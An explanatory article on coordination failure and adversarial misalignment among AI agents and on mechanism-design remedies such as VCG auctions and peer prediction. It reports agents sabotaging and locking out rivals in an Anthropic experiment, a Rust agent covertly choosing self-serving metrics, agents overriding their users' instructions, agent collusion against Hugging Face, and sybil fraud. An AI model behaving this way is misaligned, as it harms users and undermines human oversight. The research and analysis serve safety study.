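# Mechanism design and multi-agent learning against coordination and adversarial failures among AI systems

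## Coordination failure and adversarial misalignment among AI systems

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions to pursue a goal. Today it is usually a trained program, or a language model with tools such as a code editor, a web browser or a payment account. Several agents acting in the same environment, such as trading programs in a market or coding assistants in a shared repository, form a multi-agent system. Most AI safety research concerns a single agent and the people who set its task, while multi-agent safety concerns failures between agents, which can occur even when every agent does what its designers intended.

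In a coordination failure, AI agents with compatible goals clash or waste resources because they do not work together. In adversarial misalignment, one agent exploits gaps in another agent's world model or success metric, which leads the second agent to act against its own goal. The proposed remedies come from economics, game theory and machine learning, and nearly all of them are expressed in terms of games.

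### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game is any situation in which each agent's outcome depends on what the others do. A payoff is a number that measures how good an outcome is for one agent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents, A and B, choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect, and they cannot make a binding agreement beforehand. Each cell below gives A's payoff first and B's second.

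| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| A defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what the others do. If B cooperates, A gets 2 by cooperating and 3 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Defection is A's best response in both cases, so it is a dominant strategy, meaning an action at least as good as any other whatever the other agents do. The same is true for B, so both defect and each gets 1. Mutual defection is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies (the rules by which agents choose actions based on what they observe) in which no agent gains by changing only its own policy. Yet each agent would get 2 if both cooperated, so mutual defection is off the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes from which no agent can gain without another losing. A social dilemma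 is any game in which each agent gains by defecting, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect.

Defection follows from the payoffs, so the agents do not have to be stupid or malicious to defect. A smarter pair facing the same payoffs would have the same reason to defect.

Coordination can also fail when agents share a goal. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a collision. Both keeping left is an equilibrium, and so is both keeping right, but they may collide if each follows a different one. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 was trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right for emergency vehicles, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. This pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with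 2 of 40 for pairs without the special training. The models are old and the sample is small, but the result does not depend on poor driving, since each model followed a rule that works well among drivers who share it.

Constant-sum games, such as chess and two-player poker, are at the opposite extreme, since one side's gain is the other's loss. A designer can build a strong player for these games without knowing anything about its future opponents, because an equilibrium strategy guarantees a certain payoff even if the other side departs from the equilibrium. Hammond and colleagues point out that this guarantee is lost as soon as interests overlap. There are then many incompatible ways to play well, and an agent that does very well with one partner may fail with the next. Most real interactions between agents are mixed-motive, like the prisoner's dilemma, meaning that the agents' interests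 partly align and partly conflict.

### Manheim's five failure modes

*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) catalogues what can go wrong between agents. It starts from Goodhart's law, a familiar problem with single agents. An agent pursues a metric, a measurable proxy for its designers' goal, and optimising the metric hard tends to make it diverge from that goal. Other agents complicate this problem because their actions can change how the metric relates to the goal. Manheim uses the term multi-agent optimisation failure for cases where an agent that can achieve good outcomes in some scenarios damages its own outcome because of what others do. These failures may or may not involve malice, and the agents can be of any type.

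The mildest of Manheim's five modes is accidental steering, in which several agents together push a system into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. Fishing fleets in separate waters can each see only their own fish, and their combined catch can pass the threshold at which the whole population collapses. Manheim also cites two simple pricing bots on Amazon that together drove the price of an ordinary biology book to tens of millions of dollars. Coordination failure and adversarial misalignment are the second and third modes. In the fourth, input spoofing and filtering, an opponent plants false evidence for a victim to learn from, or hides true evidence. Fake product reviews are a common example. In the fifth, goal co-option, the opponent controls the computer system that the victim runs on or relies on, and can directly rewrite the victim's rewards, outputs or data.

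Manheim defines coordination failure as a clash between agents whose goals are potentially compatible, and he models it as a contest over a fixed resource. Each agent has limited funds, bids some of them for the resource, and receives a share in proportion to its bid:

share of agent *i* = (bid of agent *i*) / (sum of all bids)

Each agent uses whatever it has left after bidding to put its share of the resource to use. All the agents benefit from their combined use of the resource, so bidding divides a fixed quantity, while using the resource can improve everyone's result.

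Suppose two agents have the same goal and a budget of 10 each. If both bid 1, each gets half of the resource and has 9 left, so they have 18 in total for useful work. If both bid 4, each still gets half, but they have only 12 left in total, so the extra 6 they spent gained them nothing.

Two agents with a common goal would have no reason to bid 4 if each knew that the other shared its goal and judged its own bid by the joint result. Manheim's agents lack that knowledge, and each optimises its own metric. To extend the example, suppose that each agent's metric is its own output, which equals its share of the resource times the money it has left. Two bids of 1 then give each agent 4.5, and two bids of 4 give each 3. If one agent bids 4 and the other bids 1, the high bidder takes four fifths of the resource, keeps 6 and scores 4.8, while the low bidder gets a fifth, keeps 9 and scores 1.8. This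 is a prisoner's dilemma, and the high bid is dominant. If both agents instead optimise their joint output, the low bid is best whatever the other agent does, because two low bids yield 9 together, one of each yields 6.6 and two high bids yield 6. The designers may have had the same goal in mind in both cases, and the agents' behaviour differs only because the metric does.

Language models can produce waste of this kind on a much larger scale. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a post by the Frontier Red Team at the AI company Anthropic, describes an experiment in which agents had to manage queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents wrote programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the programs made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

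Contention over a resource can cause losses beyond the money spent on it. When agents differ in ability, a less capable one may win the resource and use it badly, which harms its own goal as well as everyone else's. When they differ in preferences, each has a reason to fight over the allocation even though it gains from all the uses. Manheim's example is research funding, where scientists spend effort on winning grants instead of on science, sometimes causing a net loss. Drawing on the political economist Elinor Ostrom's work on common resources, he adds that people can prevent overuse only if they anticipate or notice the conflict and can devise a reliable mechanism to handle it.

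Adversarial misalignment differs in that one party profits from the failure. By Manheim's definition, it can occur when a victim has an incomplete model of how an opponent can influence the system. The opponent uses its model of the victim to select cases where the victim's model performs poorly or the victim's choices serve the opponent. For example, some electricity grids set producers' output and prices with an optimisation program whose criteria are public. A company that owns power plants or lines can schedule maintenance around those criteria to shift prices in its favour, as Enron legally did. The program correctly solved the problem its designers had specified, but that problem did not include owners who planned around the program.

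One of his formal models shows how an opponent can turn the victim's own optimisation to its use. The victim's metric is its goal plus some irrelevant quantity X:

M(victim) = G(victim) + X

The opponent, having seen this, picks a metric of its own, the product of its goal and X:

M(opponent) = G(opponent) × X

If X varies around zero, the opponent's metric carries no information about the opponent's goal across all possible states of the world, because X is negative as often as it is positive. But the victim selects states in which its own metric is high, and X tends to be high in those states too. Among them, the opponent's metric rises and falls with the opponent's goal, so even weak pressure on that metric moves the outcome in the opponent's favour. Manheim calls this adversarial optimisation theft. In the companion model, adversarial goal poisoning, the opponent exploits noise in the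 victim's measurements.

Remedies for coordination failure can rely on the agents' cooperation, while remedies for adversarial misalignment have to withstand attempts to defeat them. For example, two agents that overbid for a resource would both welcome a rule that limited bids, but a market manipulator would look for a way around it.

### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Manheim sorts failures by what is wrong with an agent's model or metric, while Hammond and colleagues sort them by the agents' objectives and by whether anyone wants the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with exactly the same objective, as with the drivers whose conventions clash. Two agents competing for a single prize do not count, because their objectives are symmetrical rather than identical. Conflict is any outcome off the Pareto frontier where objectives differ but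 overlap, including wars, lawsuits and overfished lakes. Collusion is unwanted cooperation, as when competing sellers settle on a high price at their customers' expense.

The categories in the two schemes only partly overlap. Manheim's coordination failure covers all miscoordination, as well as conflict in which the goals could in principle have been reconciled. Adversarial misalignment is not a separate category in Hammond and colleagues' newer scheme, where deception and attacks on other agents appear among seven "risk factors" that can contribute to any of the three failures. The seven are information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security. Collusion has only a marginal place in Manheim's account, since his definition requires an agent to harm itself and successful colluders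 benefit. Hammond and colleagues call his paper the closest precursor of their own, but doubt that over-optimisation can explain every way groups of agents fail.

They also expect miscoordination to decrease as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another. They do not expect the same for conflict and collusion, because in those cases the agents' objectives diverge from the desired outcome, and agents that pursue those objectives more skillfully may make the problem worse.

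### Why safe agents can form an unsafe group

Two formal results show that a group of AI agents can be unsafe even if each agent is safe alone. Mathematically, the group is a larger agent, and safety certificates for its members do not cover it. *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents, neither of which can reach any forbidden capability alone, can reach one together. Its counterexample needs only three capabilities, the third of which requires the first two in combination. For example, an agent that can read confidential files but has no outside connection cannot leak them, and neither can an agent with an outside connection but no access to the files, but a leak becomes possible if the two can exchange messages. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different route, using pairs of agents that are safe on every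 input when alone but unsafe as a system once they can send each other numbers.

Such proofs show that the bad case exists, but not how often it occurs. Combinations of real models provide some evidence on that. Hammond and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jones and others, who split harmful programming tasks between a capable model that refused dangerous requests and a weaker one stripped of its safeguards. Either model alone produced vulnerable code less than 3 per cent of the time, while the combination did so 43 per cent of the time. However, a human adversary split the tasks, and one of the two models was hardly safe to begin with.

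*AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tests well-behaved agents more directly, by comparing teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks. The tasks were set in two artificial workplaces, a consultancy that proposed business solutions and a software team that built products. The teams met business goals better but followed their specifications for ethical behaviour less closely. Judging by the transcripts, one cause was the division of labour. Agents given a narrow piece of the task reasoned about that piece and dropped the ethical constraints on the whole. Agents that behaved properly also did not correct those that misbehaved. *Aligning AI Teams* (2026) reports the same gap between individual models and teams of them, and identifies diffusion of responsibility as one apparent mechanism. Appointing one team member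 as safety lead and giving the team a shared document of safety specifications restored the behaviour of the single agent. The experiments used only Claude, Anthropic's family of models, so whether these measures work on other models is unknown.

The position paper *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) describes experiments that gave every agent the same standards of conduct and varied only the order in which the agents spoke. The outcomes changed dramatically. The paper concludes that improving the components is the wrong approach, and that better methods of aggregating the agents' answers also fall short. The first conclusion seems right for the settings tested. The second is less convincing as an argument against designing rules in general, since the speaking order is itself a rule that designers can choose well or badly.

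*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) fairly objects that the experimental studies of aligned agents in misaligned groups use different notions of alignment, and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. Interaction might have amplified small flaws already present in each agent. Whether it did matters little to someone deciding whether to deploy a team of agents, because no available agent is free of flaws and tests on single agents did not predict how the team behaved. Where agents serve different people, even perfect alignment would not suffice in theory, because two agents that faithfully represent users with opposed interests will also be in conflict.

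### A turf war over one codebase

Anthropic staged that last situation in August 2026. The researchers started three instances of the same Claude model, each working on its own virtual machine through Claude Code, the company's programming tool. A fourth machine held the server side of an application, written in Python. Each instance had instructions to move that code to a new programming language, with a different target language for each. At first, no instance had any indication that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the exercise 120 times for each model.

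The agents came into conflict whichever model they ran on. They quickly took one another's edits for deliberate obstruction, protected their own work and began to sabotage their rivals', in some cases with programs that ran unattended and disguised their origin. No agent had started out hostile or been instructed to be, but each mistook the others' instruction-following for aggression and retaliated.

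The post sorts the endings into four classes. A run ended by force if one agent shut the others out of the system, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all agreed to a resolution, such as standing down. The remaining runs never settled. Under Mythos 5, one of the newer models in the test, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce. Most runs under two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not end, with dozens of conflicts still open at the four-hour limit. Runs under Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours. In many of the truces, the agents apologised to one another in notes, removed their malicious code, explained that their instructions were in conflict and asked for a human to step in.

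The 98 per cent figure measures how the conflicts ended, so it does not prove that better models solve the problem by themselves. Some truces under Mythos 5 and its predecessor Mythos Preview came only after one agent had locked out the others and then reversed itself. The post concludes that the ability to make peace does not rise steadily with other capabilities, and that a more capable model can take forceful action sooner. A twenty-minute lockout that is harmless on a test server could do lasting damage at a hospital or bank before the agent reversed it. All three agents were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to recognise one another's situation, and agents from rival companies would lack that advantage. The experiment does count against a simple version of the forecast that conflict gets worse as models improve, since the newer models ended far more of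 their conflicts by agreement.

In several runs, Mythos 5 agents proposed reaching agreement through a tournament in which they would build the application in each language, measure its performance and let the winner have the codebase. An agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, reasoned in its private notes about which measures would look neutral enough for the others to accept but would still probably favour Rust. It reminded itself not to be seen as "metric shopping". The agents assigned to Go and TypeScript lost, conceded gracefully and abandoned their users' instructions.

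This is a much better way to resolve a conflict than sabotage, but the procedure has two defects. First, the Rust agent used its model of what the others would accept to choose a metric that served its own goal, which is close to adversarial misalignment as Manheim defines it. Second, the agents settled a question that belonged to their users, none of whom had agreed that speed should decide it. Whoever sets the rules needs a reason to set them fairly, and agents that improvise their own institutions don't provide one.

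*Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026), a commentary for the Cooperative AI Foundation, contrasts the experiment with incidents of collusion, such as the one in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents joined forces to attack the company Hugging Face. Training an agent to defer to its peers might prevent a turf war but make collusion easier. Training it to hold to its task against outside influence might make collusion harder but turf wars more likely, and might also leave it less willing to accept correction from people. Anderson thinks researchers are far from knowing how to balance these aims, and the evidence so far gives little reason to disagree.

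### The limits of restraint and oversight

Manheim considers several proposals for avoiding these failures, including building agents that optimise less and keeping a human in control, and finds that each leaves part of the problem unsolved. A satisficing agent stops at a good enough result, and a quantilizer picks at random among its best-rated options instead of taking the very best. Both designs may keep an agent from exploiting others or accidentally wrecking a system, but they do not protect it from agents without these limits or from failures that emerge when many agents interact. Total isolation would work if it were never breached, which is uncertain, and an isolated agent cannot do most of the jobs people want agents for. Formal safety guarantees are sometimes possible for self-driving cars because the physics of collisions is so well understood, but few other domains are understood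 that well.

AI systems can act too quickly for humans to oversee them. Manheim judged human oversight already infeasible in many systems in 2019, and where it is feasible, he expects it to prevent exploitation no better than people do now. The turf war suggests a partial exception, because agents that recognise a conflict and stop to ask can give a human time to act. In that experiment, however, the agents recognised the conflict only after the sabotage.

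These doubts rest on a general argument. Every agent works from a simplified model of its surroundings, and an agent whose model is simpler than the system it tries to control will control it imperfectly. Other agents make the system much more complex because they are also modelling and reacting. Manheim illustrates this with poker. Ignoring betting, Texas Hold'em has about 2.8 × 10¹² possible situations with two players and about 3.3 × 10¹⁵ with three. Betting adds the harder task of inferring what other players know from actions that may be meant to mislead. No agent can represent all of this, so some room for error or exploitation always remains. Manheim concludes that a combination of methods may mitigate multi-agent failures but not eliminate them. The argument shows that such failures are possible in any sufficiently complex system, but not how frequent or severe they must be, and the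 choice of remedy can still make a large difference to both.

Remedies fall into three families. The first changes the rules, so that agents face different payoffs or options. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a fine of 2 for defecting cuts the lone defector's payoff from 3 to 1 and the payoff of mutual defection from 1 to −1, which makes cooperation the dominant strategy. The second gives agents better models of one another. A driver who can predict that the oncoming car will keep left can avoid a crash by keeping left too. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, however, defection remains the best response even if an agent can predict its partner's move perfectly. The third trains agents to cooperate, by changing what they value or the partners they learn with. An agent that values the other's payoff as much as its own scores 4 if it cooperates with a cooperator and 3 if it defects.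 Against a defector, it scores 3 if it cooperates and 2 if it defects. It therefore cooperates in both cases, even with partners who take advantage of it.

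## Mechanism design: rules that make honest reporting pay

A fine of 2 for defecting solves the prisoner's dilemma, but whoever sets the fine has to know the payoffs, and designers often do not. For example, the operator of a computing cluster with two free slots may want to give them to the agents that would use them best. But only the agents know what a slot is worth to them, and each has a reason to exaggerate. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which agents produce a good outcome even though each reports whatever suits it.

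Economists call an agent's private information its type. A social choice rule assigns an outcome to every combination of types. For example, a rule might give the slots to the two agents that value them most. A mechanism is the set of rules, payments or institutions that determines what agents can do and what they get for it. It implements a social choice rule if the agents' own choices lead to the outcome the rule prescribes.

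A mechanism is incentive compatible if telling the truth is each agent's best choice. In the strong form, called strategy-proofness, truth-telling is a dominant strategy, so an agent does not have to guess what the others will do. In the weaker, Bayesian form, truth-telling is best on average, provided that the others are also truthful and the agent has the right probabilities for their types.

### The revelation principle

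A mechanism could be an auction, a vote, a negotiation or a lottery, and a designer cannot examine every possibility. Because of the revelation principle, the designer only needs to consider mechanisms that ask agents to report their types and in which honesty is an equilibrium. These can produce any outcome that another mechanism produces in equilibrium.

Suppose two agents compete for one slot in a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Each knows only that the other's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10. In equilibrium, each bids half its value, so an agent that values the slot at 8 bids 4. Now suppose a proxy asks each agent for its value and bids half the answer. Telling the proxy 6 instead of 8 has the same effect as bidding 3 instead of 4 in the original auction, which can't benefit the agent because 4 is its equilibrium bid. The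 agent therefore has no reason to lie to the proxy, and the same agent wins at the same price as before. The argument works for any mechanism, because a designer can always build the equilibrium strategies into the rules.

The revelation principle is most useful for proving that a result is impossible. If no mechanism with honest reporting as an equilibrium can achieve the result, no other mechanism can either. But a mechanism where honest reporting is an equilibrium may also have other equilibria, which matters for some of the schemes below.

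### The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment

Suppose the operator wants to maximise the total value that the agents get from the slots. It collects their reported values and picks the allocation with the highest total. Without payments, every agent would claim an enormous value.

One cure is to pay each agent the sum of the values that the others report for the chosen allocation. An agent's payoff is then its own true value plus the others' reported values. The operator maximises the agent's *reported* value plus the others' reported values, so an agent that reports honestly gets the operator to maximise exactly what the agent itself wants. This would be ruinously expensive, but the operator can charge each agent an amount that the agent's own report cannot affect without changing its incentives. The standard choice is the highest total that the others could have reached without the agent. The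 net result is the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment, which carries the names of the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973:

payment of agent *i* = (highest total value to the others if *i* were absent) − (total value to the others in the chosen allocation)

Each agent pays the loss that its presence causes the others. With a single item for sale, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

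With two slots and three agents that each want one, valued at 10, 7 and 4, the payments come out as follows.

| Agent | Value of a slot | Others' best total without it | Others' total as allocated | Payment | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 11 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 7 | 14 | 10 | 4 | 3 |
| C | 4 | 17 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

No bidder gains by lying about what a slot is worth to it. If A bids 5, it still wins and still pays 4, and if it bids less than 4, it loses a slot it values at 10. If C bids 8, it takes B's slot but pays 7 for a slot it values at 4.

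These rules also remove the waste of agents fighting over a resource. In Manheim's contest, agents use up their funds by bidding, but under VCG submitting a bid uses up no funds. If A and B both doubled their bids, each would still get one slot and pay 4. The operator collects 8 and can spend it on more capacity, whereas effort spent fighting over slots is lost. Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, add that bidders have no reason to spend resources learning what their competitors want.

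The same chapter presents a theorem showing that, under weak assumptions about the possible valuations, VCG is the only mechanism of its kind that makes truth-telling dominant, always picks the efficient allocation and neither charges nor pays losing bidders. A designer who wants to avoid VCG's drawbacks therefore has to give up one of these properties, and some designers now use machine learning to search for acceptable trade-offs.

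Facebook was selling advertisements through a VCG auction by 2014, when Varian and Harris published *The VCG Auction in Theory and Practice*. But Ausubel and Milgrom describe the general version, for packages of different goods, as largely unused, and they blame its weaknesses more than its complexity. For sellers, the most important weakness is low revenue. Suppose two agents each value one slot at 10, while a rival needs both slots and values the pair at 10 and a single slot at nothing. The two agents win and pay nothing, because the others would be no better off if either dropped out. The seller could have got 10 by auctioning the pair as one lot. An operator that only wants its cluster used well can accept low revenue, but the zero price also creates an opportunity for fraud.

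### False names

If a single agent that values the pair of slots at 8 replaces the two agents and bids honestly, it loses to the rival, which pays 8. It can instead enter under two identities and bid 10 for one slot under each. The two bids total 20, against the rival's 10, so each identity wins a slot. Without the first identity, the best total for the others would be 10, and they also get 10 in the chosen allocation, so the first identity pays nothing. The second pays nothing for the same reason. The agent gets both slots free, although the rival values them more, and the operator's revenue falls from 8 to 0.

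Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2002), in *The Effect of False-name Bids in Combinatorial Auctions*, prove that this is not a peculiarity of VCG. No auction for packages of goods can always be efficient and also make honest bidding under one name a dominant strategy. Their proof works with general values, but numbers make it easier to follow:

1. Two agents want one slot each, a different one, and value it at 10. A third wants the pair at 12. Efficiency requires the first two to win. Neither can pay much more than 2, because it would still win if it claimed a value just above 2, and an honest auction cannot charge a bidder more than the value it claims.
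2. A single agent that values each slot at 10 could pose as both winners and pay about 4 in total. To make this pointless, the auction must charge the agent no more than about 4 when it bids honestly under one name.
3. An agent that values each slot at 5 should lose to the bidder who values the pair at 12. But it can claim to value each slot at 10, win both and pay about 4 for slots worth 10 to it. Lying pays, so the auction fails.

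VCG is safe from false names when bidders satisfy a condition called gross substitutes, meaning that a rise in the price of some goods never makes a bidder want less of the others. In the example, if the rival valued a single slot at 5 instead of nothing, each false identity would pay 5 for depriving the rival of that slot, so the fraud would cost 10 and yield 8. Ausubel and Milgrom show that one bidder who violates the condition is enough to bring the weaknesses back, given suitable values for the other bidders. Computing jobs often violate it, since a job that needs eight machines at once has no use for seven.

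If the condition fails, the designer can still make false names unprofitable by accepting that the goods may not go to those who value them most. Yokoo, Sakurai and Matsubara (2000) propose such an auction in *Robust Combinatorial Auction Protocol Against False-Name Bids*. In simulations, it did better than always selling all the goods as a single bundle.

When this work appeared, people could easily get extra identities by opening new e-mail addresses, but a person still had to run each account. An AI agent can start copies of itself and let each copy run an account. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) studies a single language-model agent that does this in a simulated marketplace, posting fraudulent listings under many identities in varied wording. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network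 for AI agents, to only around 17,000 people. The figure does not prove fraud, because one person may have good reasons to run many agents, but it means that the number of accounts is a poor guide to the number of separate interests behind them.

Auction theory usually treats each identity as a separate agent, but *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (2025) points out that this assumption fails when creating an identity costs almost nothing. A fee above 4 per identity would make the fraud in the example unprofitable, but it would also keep agent B out of the earlier auction, where B gained only 3 by bidding honestly. Verifying the person or company behind each account avoids this problem, but it does not stop an attacker from taking over other people's agents.

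### Bidder rings

Separate agents can collude to get the same result as one agent bidding under false names. Suppose two agents value one slot each at 4 and face the rival that values the pair at 10. If they bid honestly, both lose. If both bid 10, each wins a slot for free, and neither can gain by backing out of the agreement. In most auctions, collusion takes place among bidders who could have won, but under VCG even bidders who would have lost can profit from it.

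Likely winners can also pay a competitor to withdraw. In the auction with values of 10, 7 and 4, A and B pay 4 each only because C wants a slot. If C stays out, A and B pay nothing and save 8 in total, which they can share with C. Bachrach, Zadimoghaddam and Key note in *A Cooperative Approach to Collusion in Auctions* that colluders still have to agree on how to divide the gain. But they do not have to worry much about cheating, because to win a slot after taking the money, C would have to outbid B and pay 7 for something worth 4.

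Such agreements are harder to keep in a first-price auction. A ring saves money there only if its chosen winner bids low, and the other members are then tempted to bid slightly more. *Bidder collusion* (2006) shows that a ring unable to control its members' bids can still suppress all competition among them in a second-price auction, but not in a first-price one. A designer who expects rings may therefore prefer the first-price format, even though honest bidders then have to guess what others will bid.

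### Two impossibility theorems

VCG also depends on payments, and many group decisions do not involve any. The three agents in Anthropic's turf war, for example, could have voted on which programming language to use. Suppose each votes for one language, and Rust wins ties. The Rust agent and the Go agent vote for their own languages. The TypeScript agent prefers Go to Rust. If it votes honestly, the three languages tie and Rust wins. If it votes for Go, Go wins, so it has a reason to misreport.

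The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved independently in the 1970s, shows that a better voting rule cannot fully solve this problem. It applies to rules that use voters' rankings to choose one outcome without chance, when at least three outcomes can win and voters may have any ranking. The only such rules that make honesty dominant are dictatorships, in which one voter always gets its way. Gibbard also proved a more general result that covers mechanisms that do not use rankings. If a mechanism has more than two possible outcomes and no dictator, and participants may have any preferences, then someone's best action sometimes depends on what others do.

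Relaxing one of these conditions can make honesty dominant. VCG works because it applies to a restricted set of preferences, in which every agent prefers to pay less and none cares who gets the other slot. Honesty can also be dominant in a vote if the options lie on a line and each agent prefers those nearer its ideal. For example, if agents vote on what share of a budget to spend on testing, the operator can adopt the median of their ideal shares. An agent that wants more than the median cannot raise it by exaggerating. Choosing one ballot at random also makes honesty dominant, but the outcome then depends on chance.

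Manheim cites Gibbard's 1973 paper for the remark that coordination "can in general be considered impossible", but the theorem does not support so broad a claim. It rules out a mechanism that always gives every agent a best action, whatever its preferences and whatever the others do, but agents can still reach a good outcome in equilibrium. The theorem also applies poorly to coordination failure as Manheim defines it, where the agents' goals are potentially compatible. If all the agents rank the options in the same way, a majority vote gives them their common favourite and nobody gains by lying. The drivers who follow different conventions for emergency vehicles fail to coordinate because they lack a shared rule, even though none of them has lied. Manheim's more modest claim, that coordination is especially hard when agents do not fully know one another's goals, is sound. He also notes that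 agents can exploit coordination mechanisms but that designers can sometimes prevent this.

The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem concerns a trade between one seller and one buyer, and it applies even with payments. Each knows its own value for an item and has only probabilities for the other's. The two values are independent and come from continuous ranges that overlap, so neither side can be sure that a trade is worthwhile. No mechanism can then meet all of these conditions:

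- Honesty is an equilibrium, even in the weaker Bayesian sense.
- Trade happens whenever the buyer values the item more than the seller does.
- Neither side expects to lose by taking part.
- Nobody outside the trade has to subsidise it.

VCG needs a subsidy when it is used for trade between buyers and sellers. If a buyer values a slot at 9 and the seller values it at 5, the buyer pays 5, the seller's loss from giving it up, while the seller receives 9, the slot's value to the buyer. An outside party has to supply the missing 4. Vickrey in 1961 called this the "basic drawback" of his scheme for two-sided markets. A marketplace where AI agents resell computing time to one another would therefore have to find a subsidy or let some worthwhile trades fail.

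### Paying for reports that nobody can check

A bidder that lies under VCG can overpay for a slot or lose one it wanted. An agent that reviews a program for bugs has no such stake in its report. If nobody else can tell whether the program is safe, the report can be checked only against other reports. Peer prediction is a family of mechanisms that pay agents based on this comparison.

Suppose half of all programs contain a bug, and two agents independently inspect each program and judge correctly 80 per cent of the time. If both report honestly, their reports match 68 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). If each agent earns 1 when the reports match, honesty is a best response to honesty, because an agent that reverses its report matches only 32 per cent of the time and one that always reports a bug matches half the time. But if both agents always report a bug, their reports always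 match and neither has to inspect the programs. This uninformative equilibrium earns each agent 1 per program, compared with an average of 0.68 when both are honest.

The scheme also discourages honest reporting when bugs are rare. If only one program in ten has a bug, an agent that thinks it has found one should expect the other agent to disagree with a probability of about 62 per cent. Its best response to an honest partner is then not to report the bug, so the rare cases that matter most go unreported.

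Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply a more careful version to language models. Their mechanism rewards an answer for helping to predict another answer, whether or not the two agree. One model is the source, another is the target, and a third, the expert, estimates the probability of the target's answer before and after seeing the source's. The source scores

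log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The expert earns more the more accurate its own probabilities are. Every pair of models takes its turn as source and target.

In the example of the two bug inspectors, using natural logarithms, honest agents score about 0.07 on average. An agent that reverses its reports while the other stays honest scores about −0.21. If both always report a bug, the expert learns to expect that answer with certainty, the source adds no information, and the score is 0. Always reporting a bug is still an equilibrium, but it no longer scores higher than honesty. Coordinated lying remains a problem because if both agents reverse every report, each report predicts the other as well as before, and an expert that has learned the pattern gives them the same 0.07. This is consistent with the theorem that Qiu and colleagues use, which shows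 that no equilibrium gives a higher score than the honest one but allows others to give the same score.

The theorem assumes that all the models start from the same probabilities for one another's answers. Qiu and colleagues call this assumption unrealistic and prove that honesty is still approximately an equilibrium without it if the pools of participants and experts are large and representative. They also took an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made deceptive and trained it on peer prediction scores. This restored most of its lost truthfulness, even though the expert model had only 135 million parameters. Small models asked to grade answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the gap was more than a hundredfold.

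These results are encouraging for supervising strong models with weak ones, but agents can agree and still be wrong. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) assumes that the agents' reports are independent given the truth, on the grounds that the agents run separately. But agents that run separately can still make the same errors. Two copies of one model may both mistake the same harmless line for a bug, and each then earns a reward because its mistake predicts the other's. Using a varied set of models should reduce this risk, though models trained on similar data may still share errors.

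### Language models as bidders

Incentive compatibility makes honesty the best choice, but an agent still has to recognise that it is, and people often don't. In experiments on second-price auctions, they tend to bid more than the item is worth to them.

In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) ran auctions with three language-model bidders, whose values lay between 0 and 49 dollars. They compared sealed bids with an ascending clock, in which the price rises in steps and each bidder only decides whether to stay or leave. The last bidder left wins and pays the price at which the final competitor left. The sealed-bid auction uses the equivalent rule, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. The table gives the average difference between bid and value, in dollars.

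| Model | Sealed bid | Ascending clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The models bid too little on average, and some sealed bids missed the true value by 10 to 20 dollars. The clock auction helps because of a property called obvious strategy-proofness. While the price is below a bidder's value, leaving gains it nothing, and staying until the price reaches its value can do no worse. The bidder can see this without working out what the others might do, whereas a sealed bid requires it to separate its chance of winning from the price it would pay.

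Wording also made a difference. Laying out the possible payoffs roughly halved the errors. In a related task, where the models played students ranking schools, briefly explaining why honest ranking was safe cut the average error from 4.2 to 0.2 per cent. Prompts to think about opponents' beliefs made choices worse overall, which makes sense in games where the best action does not depend on the opponents. The models' explanations of their auction plans did not improve along with their bids, so an operator checking whether agents understand an auction should look at the bids.

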